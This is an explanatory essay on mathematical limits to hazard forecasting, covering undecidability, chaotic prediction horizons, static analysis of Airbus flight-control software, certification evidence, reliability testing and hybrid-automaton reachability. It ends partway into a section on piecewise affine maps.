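# Limits of Predicting Hazards from Formal Models

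## Hazard forecasts and two mathematical limits on prediction

A hazard is a condition or event that could cause harm, such as a bug in a flight-control program, a storm, or a loss of cooling in a reactor. A hazard forecast is a statement about whether, how often or when a hazard will lead to harm. Engineers and risk analysts derive many of these forecasts from a formal model, which is a description of a system exact enough that its consequences can be calculated or proved. Program code is a formal model of what a computer will do, the equations of fluid motion are a model of the atmosphere, and a fault tree (a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole) is a model of a power plant.

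Mathematicians have found two limits on what anyone can derive from formal models. First, some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program. Second, some systems that follow exact laws show sensitive dependence, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones, so a forecast becomes worthless after a certain time. Both limits hold under precise conditions, which a given hazard forecast may or may not meet.

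### Hazard and risk

The usual definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A hazard, in their usage, is simply a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source will turn into actual damage. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, and crossing it in a large liner carries little. A risk analysis then has to answer three questions:

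1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. *Probabilistic risk analysis*, an entry on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) website, defines risk by the same three questions as Kaplan and Garrick, and Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still cites their 1981 paper for her definition.

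In their definition, Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, so an analyst can state a probability for an event that has never occurred. They also responded to a critic's objection that any list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite. They added a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of, and gave it its own probability. Analysts can always use the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet as evidence. They can therefore put a number on what they may have missed, though it still depends heavily on judgement.

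### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A programmer who wants to know what can go wrong with a program might first ask whether it will ever stop once it runs. The halting problem is the task of answering that question correctly for every program, and no program can do it. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a proof only a few lines long in a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965). He had heard a proof from Alan Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 but had forgotten the details. Strachey's proof goes as follows.

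1. Suppose that a program T exists which takes the text of any program, always finishes, and correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program P that runs T on P's own text. If T outputs "stops", P enters an endless loop. If T outputs "runs forever", P stops at once.
3. Either output is now wrong. "Stops" makes P loop, and "runs forever" makes P stop.
4. T was supposed to be right about every program, so T cannot exist.

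Step 2 needs a program that can refer to its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that every general-purpose programming language allows this. Credit for the halting theorem is hard to assign to one person. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) finds the familiar self-referential argument in Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in the later work of Martin Davis.

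Stopping is rarely the hazard that worries anyone. But the same difficulty affects nearly every question about what programs do, as Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and for each such property it excludes a general method of deciding which programs have it. A simple construction shows why. Let X be some forbidden act, such as erasing a database. Take any program M and build a wrapper around it that first runs M, with no outside effects, and then does X if M stops. The wrapper does X exactly when M stops. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever does X would therefore solve the halting problem. (Proofs that harm by an AI system is undecidable rest on this same construction.)

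The theorem concerns behaviour over an unlimited run and leaves other facts about a program open to routine checking. The online explainer *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can settle by running it for five steps. More important for hazard forecasts, the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs but not an answer for a given program. Rice wrote in 1953, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

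An online collaboration showed how far special methods can go by settling the halting question for an entire class of small programs. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. They enumerated 181,385,789 machines with five internal states and decided whether each one halts. Because they had no universal method, they built a series of partial ones. Most of these replace the exact set of configurations that a machine passes through with a larger, simpler set, and then show that even the larger set contains no halting configuration. These methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have discovered that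 it never halts by running it step by step.

Mathematics provides harder individual cases of the halting problem. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) includes a machine of 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is false. For a decade nobody knew whether that machine halts. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis, which two independent groups confirmed the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof shows that this machine never halts, but the general halting problem remains undecidable.

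Any fixed set of axioms may fail to settle some instances. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but the theory cannot prove that it does. Ordinary software is unlikely to contain such a machine by accident. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reports simulations on 2.2 million random programs, in which difficulties came from programs built to cause them and seldom from typical ones.

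### Why watching can confirm a violation but not compliance

Safety requirements often take the form "the program never does X". If a test run does X at step 4,000, anyone can confirm the violation by rerunning the program to that step. But a program that runs for a million steps without doing X may still do it at the next step, and the same holds after a billion. Running a program for long enough will therefore eventually reveal any violation, but it can't show that a program that might keep running will never do X.

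Reading a program's code can establish that it never does X in many cases where watching it run cannot, but no method can do this for every compliant program. If a method eventually produced a certificate for every program that never does X, and for no other, we could apply it to the wrapper around M while also running M itself. Eventually, either M would stop or a certificate would show that the wrapper never does X, and hence that M never stops. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

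Pérez-Acle gives an example that doesn't involve self-reference. A program tests every even number from 4 upward and does X if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any feasible test, and certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture. A requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer" is even harder to check, because no finite record can show whether a program meets it. The next request may go unanswered, and a request that seems to have been ignored may still get an answer later.

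Real computers have finite memory and real missions end, which removes the undecidability but leaves most of the difficulty. One can decide whether a program does X within an hour by running it for an hour. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must spend essentially the whole time budget on some programs. A self-contained program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m distinct configurations, so if it has not done X after that many steps, it has begun to repeat itself and will never do X. For 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes return no verdict or a wrong one.

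### Sensitive dependence and the prediction horizon

In all the cases above, the analyst knows the exact code and starting state but lacks a way to compute the answer. Sensitive dependence limits prediction when the analyst knows the starting state only approximately, even if each step of the calculation is easy.

The systems in question are deterministic, which means that a given state always leads to the same later history. Determinism does not guarantee predictability, a confusion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) is at pains to clear up. The same entry gives the usual definition of sensitive dependence. For almost every starting state, and almost every other state close to it, the distance between the two histories grows approximately as

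d(t) = d(0) e^(λt), with λ greater than zero.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which histories that start close together separate. A system is chaotic if this separation grows exponentially while the system's motion stays within bounds and never settles into repetition. Edward Lorenz made the phenomenon famous in 1963 with a simplified weather model.

How long a forecast stays useful follows in three lines, as in Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues' review *Predictability*. Let δ be the error in the initial measurement and Δ the largest error that the user of the forecast can tolerate. After time t the error has grown to δe^(λt). The forecast fails when that equals Δ:

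δe^(λt) = Δ

Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives λt = ln(Δ/δ), and so

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary range of variation, t is the full prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run averages. A stricter tolerance gives a shorter useful time. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) traces the term "horizon of predictability" to the mathematician James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised to the public for spreading false ideas about how predictable Newton's laws make the world.

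The logarithm makes the limit severe. For a tolerable error of 10 units, the table compares a system with λ = 0.5 per day, in which errors double about every 1.4 days, with a well-behaved system whose error is δ multiplied by the number of days elapsed.

| Initial error δ | Useful forecast, exponential error growth | Useful forecast, error proportional to time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 days | 100 days |
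| 0.0001 | 23.0 days | 100,000 days |
| 0.0000001 | 36.8 days | 100 million days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds 13.8 days to the forecast range in the chaotic system, because ln(1,000)/0.5 = 13.8, but multiplies the range by a thousand in the well-behaved system. Extending the chaotic forecast tenfold, from 9.2 to 92 days, would require instruments 10^18 times more accurate. *Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) notes that physics, and not only engineering, prevents such accuracy. *On the Impact of Deterministic Chaos on Modern Science* (Leiber, 1998) describes the same limit in computer arithmetic, where a chaotic calculation loses about one binary digit of its initial data per step. It therefore loses 50 digits after about 50 steps, whereas a regular system would take about 2^50 steps to lose them.

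The formula is a simplification that assumes the error stays small and grows at a constant rate. Boffetta and colleagues spend much of their review on systems where the rate fluctuates or where large errors grow differently from tiny ones. The formula also leaves out structural model error, meaning error in the equations, which chaos also amplifies. Leiber counts model inaccuracy and outside disturbances alongside measurement error, and considers none of them negligible in practice.

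Some engineers nonetheless treat the horizon as a strict limit. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a Tunisian study of peak electricity load that used λ to set an upper bound on the performance of any forecasting method. Such a bound depends on an accurate estimate of λ and good evidence that the system is chaotic. Leiber cites the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle, who argued that about 1,000 data points are too few to conclude, as is common in the literature, that a system is governed by a chaotic law in about six dimensions.

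### When a limit bears on a forecast

The two limits differ in scope. Undecidability rules out a checker that works for all programs, but a developer usually wants a verdict on only one, and may rewrite that program until a proof succeeds. Sensitive dependence is a property of particular systems, each with its own Lyapunov exponent λ, so someone has to establish it for the system at hand.

A mathematical limit on prediction may rule out an exact forecast without ruling out a probability. Nobody can predict the state of a chaotic system on a given day beyond the prediction horizon, but the long-run frequency of dangerous states may still be calculable, and that is often what a risk analysis needs. People can also hold a reasonable degree of belief about whether a program will halt. In 2020 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured which five-state machine runs longest before halting,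 because nobody had found a better candidate in 30 years. Blanchard and colleagues later proved the conjecture.

Both limits are theorems about mathematical objects, so they apply to an aircraft or a storm only to the extent that the model resembles it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "faithful model assumption" for the supposition that the model does resemble its target, and questions whether it is adequate for nonlinear models, the kind in which chaos occurs. A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to either theorem. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Although the risk of reaching inside was trivial to calculate, he would have said there was none, because his list of scenarios did not include a snake.

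## Checking aircraft flight software for errors

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control movements into commands to the wing and tail surfaces, so an error in their programs could cause a crash. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but regulators can still approve these programs, partly because manufacturers write them under rules that make them easier to check.

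Here the mathematical limit results in false alarms, which are warnings about a program that is safe. Engineers at Airbus have tuned their analysis until it produced no false alarms on programs of hundreds of thousands of lines. Two other problems have been harder to solve. A proof covers only the properties and assumptions that someone wrote down, and no feasible amount of testing can show that the remaining failures are as rare as aviation requires.

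### Abstract interpretation on a five-line program

A run-time error is an operation a computer cannot carry out properly, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a table, or producing a number too large for the memory set aside for it (an overflow). An overflow led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

*Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation* (Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, 2015) describes tools that search for such errors. The tools always finish, and their analysis is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe as long as its stated assumptions hold. Sometimes a tool cannot determine whether an error is present. It then raises an alarm, and engineers have to find out whether the error is real.

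The tools are based on abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. Like most of the methods that Blanchard and colleagues used on five-state Turing machines, the tools replace the exact set of reachable states with an over-approximation, a simplified description that includes every state the program can reach and some it cannot. If this larger set contains no errors, the program has no errors either.

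The simplest over-approximation keeps only the smallest and largest possible value of each variable, as an interval. Take this program:

1. Read x from a sensor that gives values from 0 to 10.
2. Set y = x.
3. Set d = x − y.
4. Set z = d + 1.
5. Set r = 100 / z.

| Line | What happens in every real run | What the interval analysis computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is between 0 and 10 | x in [0, 10] |
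| 2 | y equals x | y in [0, 10] |
| 3 | d is 0 | d in [−10, 10] |
| 4 | z is 1 | z in [−9, 11] |
| 5 | r is 100 | z might be 0, so the tool reports an alarm |

The alarm is false. It comes from line 3, where the tool subtracts the largest y from the smallest x and gets −10, because intervals describe each variable separately and don't record that y always equals x. Intervals are still often good enough. If line 4 added 11 instead of 1, for example, z would lie in [1, 21], and the intervals alone would prove the division safe.

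The "octagon" method removes the alarm by also recording limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. After line 2 it stores that x − y is 0, so d is 0 and z is 1. But a program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, too many to track. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues therefore applied the method only to small groups of variables that appear together in the code (*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, 2003). On one program they formed 2,600 groups of about four variables each, but only 400 improved the result.

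A tool cannot follow every pass through a loop that may run millions of times, so it picks an upper limit and checks that the loop stays within it, a step known as widening. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the website of the Paris team that built the analyser Astrée, includes a small program that repeats the step x = 0.9x + 35. If x starts at 5, it rises to 39.5, then 70.55, and approaches 350 without reaching it. The crudest form of widening sets the limit at infinity, which produces a false overflow alarm. Astrée instead tries a series of thresholds. If these include 100 and 1,000, the first fails because 0.9 × 100 + 35 = 125, but the second works because 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 = 935. If x is at most 1,000 before a pass, it is still at most 1,000 afterwards, so a single check covers every pass.

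### Programs written to be checkable

Astrée accepts only part of the programming language C. It excludes recursion, in which a function calls itself, and dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests more memory while it runs. Developers of embedded software rarely use either, and some coding rules forbid both, according to *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012).

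Each restriction removes a source of uncertainty. Without dynamic allocation, the list of variables is fixed before take-off and the program cannot run out of memory in flight. Without recursion, the analyser can treat each function call as a copy of the function's code and examine it with the values that apply at that point. The programs that Blanchet and colleagues studied also used pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) only to pass data to functions, which makes it easier to determine which data an instruction can change.

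Flight-control programs contain one loop meant to run for the whole flight. It reads the sensors, computes the commands, sends them out and waits for the next clock tick. In a typical case given by Bertrane and colleagues, the loop runs every 10 milliseconds for 10 hours, or 3.6 million passes. Engineers give the analyser this number so it can calculate a limit on how far rounding errors build up. Without a maximum number of passes, a counter that increases by one on every pass would appear to overflow eventually.

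The same ideas appear in coding rules for other critical software. *The Power of Ten*, a set of ten rules published in 2006 by Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, forbids recursion and memory allocation after start-up, and requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a tool can prove. Even in a limited running time, a program that follows such rules has far too many possible runs to check one by one, so the analyser still needs over-approximations, which can cause false alarms.

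### Astrée on Airbus flight-control code

Even a small proportion of false alarms makes a proof impractical. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual checking. To reduce the rate, they chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that nearly every alarm was presumably false. They traced alarms to their causes and refined the analyser to remove each cause. This reduced the number of alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. In November 2003, according to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors with no false alarms.

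*Astrée*, by the Airbus engineers Delmas and Souyris, describes how they did the same for a later program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took about six hours, and the first gave 467 alarms. Many came from one operation that the program used repeatedly. In one chain of calculations, the first use made the computed range of a variable about 200 times wider. The second widened it by an even larger factor, to the largest range that the variable's number format allows. The tool's developers added an option to widen less often, and 327 alarms remained.

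Most of the remaining alarms came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries of a table. Those entries always differ by more than 1, but the analyser had lost track of how the two positions in the table were related, as it does with x and y in the example above. The engineers set it to analyse each position separately, which left 11 alarms. At least one was real. The code checked that two hardware registers held large enough values, then read them again and divided by their sum. Because the registers could change between the two readings, the sum could be zero. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

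Analysis of the larger A380's flight-control program followed. Cousot (2007) put it at a million lines, compared with 130,000 for the first version of the A340's. Bertrane and colleagues also report benchmarks on flight software of up to 808,800 lines, and an analysis of the safety monitor of a European cargo spacecraft. They analysed a C version of the monitor generated from a design model, whereas the operational version was written in Ada, another programming language. Software that runs many tasks at once has proved harder to analyse. *INS*, a project summary from the French national research agency (ANR), describes a successor to Astrée that, after four years of development, could analyse such a program of 1.6 million lines, but with many alarms.

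| Program | Lines | Running time | Alarms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A340 flight control | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| Later Airbus control program | 200,000 | 6 h per run | 467, then 0 after tuning | Delmas and Souyris |
| A380 flight control | 1,000,000 | 14 h | No false alarms | IEEE Control Systems Society; size from Cousot |
| Largest aviation benchmark | 808,800 | 50 h 13 min | 1 | Bertrane and colleagues |
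| Cargo spacecraft safety monitor | 14,000 | Under 1 h | 0 | Bertrane and colleagues |

These results are strong evidence that undecidability need not prevent a proof about a particular program. But the proof covers only run-time errors, and a program without them can still command the wrong movement. The proof is also valid only if sensor readings stay within the ranges that engineers give Astrée. And the analysis does not model how a command changes the aircraft's flight path and therefore the next sensor reading.

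### What the certification standard accepts as evidence

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE issued jointly and which regulators in the United States and Europe accept. It assigns software to levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Stricter levels have more objectives, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

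Most of the evidence consists of reviews and tests. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also measure which parts of the code the tests have run. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If a program sounds a warning when the altitude is low and the landing gear is up, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the altitude condition false, and one with only the gear condition false. This requirement dates from an earlier version of the standard. Critics have objected that it is very expensive and that studies have not established its benefit.

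DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, allows a mathematical proof to replace some of the reviews and tests. The developer must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify both the soundness of the method and every assumption behind the proof. Some testing on the real computer is still required, because a proof about the source code does not establish how the compiled program behaves on the hardware.

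Neither document requires a probability that the software will fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes the explanation in an earlier version, whose drafters had looked for numerical requirements and concluded that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level needed. *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority conceding, when the Airbus A320 introduced flight-critical digital controls, that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

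### Bugs in software that carries a proof

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program must or must not do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues investigated what can still go wrong. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers and have computer-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, feeding the systems disrupted network traffic and faulty files, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

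| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it did not |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | The specification did not require that each request take effect exactly once |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

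Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none. Mature systems without proofs had many such errors. The proofs had apparently removed the errors they covered. The remaining bugs were in a few hundred lines at the boundaries of the proved code, where its assumptions about the network, the disk or the tools were false. These are mostly structural model errors, in assumptions rather than equations. The count comes from only three prototypes, so it is weak evidence of how often such bugs occur in aircraft. The bugs' locations do indicate where to test, and a toolkit the researchers built for those boundaries detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

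*Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (Antithesis, 2026) describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but nobody had proved that these programs follow it, so their bugs are weaker evidence about the limits of proof. Antithesis also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells testing.

Astrée analyses source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it, so the compiler matters too. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more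 than 325 previously unknown bugs.

Researchers spent about six years of processor time testing the CompCert compiler and found no wrong output from its proved parts. They found errors in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor did not mention the limit. The next program in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty machine code resulted. By the mid-2010s, further studies had brought the number of known bugs in conventional compilers into the thousands without finding wrong code from CompCert's proved parts. In 2022, David Monniaux and Sylvain Boulmé examined the assumptions behind the proof and where errors could still enter, including the formal descriptions of the source language and the processor.

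### How long a test for one failure in a billion hours would take

Where proofs leave gaps, testing would have to show that the remaining failures are rare enough. Aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion (10^9) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

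A standard rule shows how much a successful test can establish. Suppose a system fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p so large that this chance would be below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

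p ≈ 3/n.

After n failure-free trials, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The same rule holds for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one computer | Time with 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
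| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take to produce its first failure if the system had a failure probability of 10^−9 for a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. The expected time is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. For one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives about 114,000 years and 11 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such equipment.

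Simulated copies cost far less today, and a million of them could accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulator produced each situation as often as it occurs in the air, and nobody has measured the frequency of conditions that arise once in a billion hours.

Repairing bugs during the test does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs one after another cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain longest are those that rarely cause failures.

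Another proposal was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could together form an excellent system. In experiments, however, different teams' programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together would require as much testing as before.

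Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. An assessor who starts with no information about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. For t equal to t₀, this is one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. An assessor could accept a shorter test only by starting with strong confidence in the software, so the question becomes where that confidence could come from.

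### Evidence from proofs and operating history

Proof may help because it supports a different kind of claim. An assessor can estimate the probability that the program has no dangerous faults, rather than estimating a tiny failure rate. If that probability is 90%, the chance of a dangerous failure over the life of the fleet is at most 10%, because a program without dangerous faults never fails dangerously. This matches the lifetime risk that Littlewood and Strigini calculated for a rate of one failure in a billion hours, without requiring 3 billion hours of testing. The two claims are not equivalent, though, because a program that does have a dangerous fault might fail often and destroy several aircraft before anyone finds the cause.

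Operating history can reduce this danger. In a 2013 paper, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combined the probability that a program is fault-free with its record in use, making pessimistic assumptions about everything else. A simple case shows the effect. Suppose again that the program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, and that the fleet has flown for some period without a failure. Let u be the chance that a faulty program would have survived that period. Its chance of surviving an equally long second period is also u. The probability of a failure in the second period, given success in the first, is then

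0.1 × u(1 − u) / (0.9 + 0.1u).

This probability is never more than about 2.6%, whatever u is. An assessor with no prior information would put it at 50%. Modest confidence from proof therefore makes operating history far more informative.

The 90% figure is the weak point. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all n of its previous projects. Starting from no other information, the probability that it succeeds on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. They also expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but not mismatches between a formal description and the real world. Fonseca and colleagues later found that most of the bugs they discovered came from such mismatches.

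With a backup system, no single program has to be as reliable. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 how to assess a complex main system together with a backup simple enough that it could be free of faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on the same demand is at most 1 in 10 million. Assessors still have to justify both figures, but it is possible to gather the evidence to do so.

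Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replied more directly to the pessimists. He argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The main result of 1993 still stands, since the 1993 paper accepted that testing can establish modest levels of reliability.

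Operating history is also much less useful when the conditions of use change. The Ariane 5 program that overflowed was reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and within 40 seconds of launch a number that had always fit in 16 bits became too large.

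## Proving that a computer-controlled machine cannot reach a dangerous state

Astrée's proofs cover a flight-control program but not the aircraft's response to its commands, and many hazards depend on both. To rule out such hazards, engineers put the program and the physics into one formal model and try to prove that the model never reaches a dangerous state.

No general procedure can determine whether a computer-controlled machine can reach a dangerous state, even for models with very simple physics. But the classic proof uses machines that store unlimited information in exact real numbers, and researchers disagree about how much the result matters for real machines. Analysts who examined ACAS X, a US system for preventing mid-air collisions, had more trouble with the size of its decision table and with assumptions about how pilots behave than with this theoretical limit.

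### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a formal model of a program that switches between modes while physical quantities change continuously. Each mode has its own law for how the quantities change. Other rules determine when the automaton may switch modes and whether a switch resets any quantity.

Suppose a thermostat controls the temperature x of a chemical tank, in degrees Celsius, and reads it once a minute.

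- While the heater is on, the temperature rises at 0.1 × (40 − x) degrees per minute.
- While the heater is off, the temperature falls at 0.1 × (x − 10) degrees per minute.
- At each reading, the thermostat turns the heater off if x is 22 or more, turns it on if x is 18 or less, and otherwise changes nothing.

The tank starts between 18 and 22 degrees, and a temperature of 25 degrees is hazardous. The reachability question is whether any run from an allowed starting state enters a hazardous state.

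An over-approximation answers it by hand. It replaces each exact law with a range of rates, which turns the model into a "rectangular" automaton.

1. Between 15 and 25 degrees, the tank heats at 1.5 to 2.5 degrees per minute and cools at 0.5 to 1.5. Keep these ranges and ignore how the rate depends on x.
2. The heater stays on after a reading only if x is below 22. Within the next minute x rises by at most 2.5, so it stays below 24.5.
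3. The heater stays off after a reading only if x is above 18. Within the next minute x falls by at most 1.5, so it stays above 16.5.
4. Both limits lie between 15 and 25, so the ranges in step 1 always apply. The tank never reaches 25 degrees, however long it runs.

If the dangerous temperature were 24 degrees, the same calculation would give a false alarm, because a tank at 22 degrees warms only to 40 − 18e^(−0.1), or about 23.7, in one minute. A slightly finer description removes the alarm by including the fact that the tank heats at no more than 1.8 degrees per minute above 22 degrees, so it cannot pass 23.8 in that minute.

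### Where reachability becomes undecidable

In the 1990s, four researchers worked out how simple a hybrid automaton must be for a general procedure to exist. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, gave a procedure that answers the reachability question for every rectangular automaton that meets two conditions:

1. It never compares quantities that change at different rates.
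2. Whenever the rate of a quantity changes, the automaton resets the quantity's value.

If either condition fails, the question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer it for every such system. The thermostat does not meet the second condition, because the tank keeps its temperature when the heater goes off, but four lines of arithmetic still settled its case.

It is undecidable whether an automaton with ordinary clocks and just one stopwatch (a clock it can pause) can reach a dangerous state. Henzinger and colleagues proved this by using such an automaton to simulate a counter machine, a program with two counters that can each hold any whole number from zero upwards. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether it holds zero. Counter machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so their halting problem is undecidable too.

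The automaton stores a counter value u as a clock reading of 2^(1−u).

| Counter value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock reading | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 1.8 × 10^−15 |

Subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock reading. All clocks run at the same speed and return to 0 when they reach 4, so a round of 4 time units brings each clock back to where it started. If clock c reads x at the start of a round, the automaton doubles it in three rounds:

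1. It resets the stopwatch to 0 at the moment c returns to 0. At the end of the round, both read x.
2. It pauses the stopwatch until c reaches 4, which takes 4 − x time units, and then lets it run for the remaining x. The stopwatch now reads 2x.
3. It resets c to 0 at the moment the stopwatch returns to 0. At the end of the round, c also reads 2x.

To add 1, the automaton has to halve the reading x. It guesses a value, doubles the guess in the same way, and continues only if the result equals x. If the hazardous mode represents the end of the counter program, the automaton can reach it exactly when the counter machine halts. A general procedure for deciding reachability would therefore solve the halting problem.

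This construction needs extremely precise clocks. If they measure time in seconds, a counter value of 50 corresponds to a reading of about two millionths of a nanosecond, and each further increment of the counter halves the reading.

### Systems that are unpredictable from an exact starting state

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore found undecidability in systems with no clocks and no separate program. Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, build on his result for piecewise affine maps. Such a map divides a space into a finite number of regions and gives each region a rule of the form x → Ax + b for moving the points in it. Applying the rules repeatedly produces a path.

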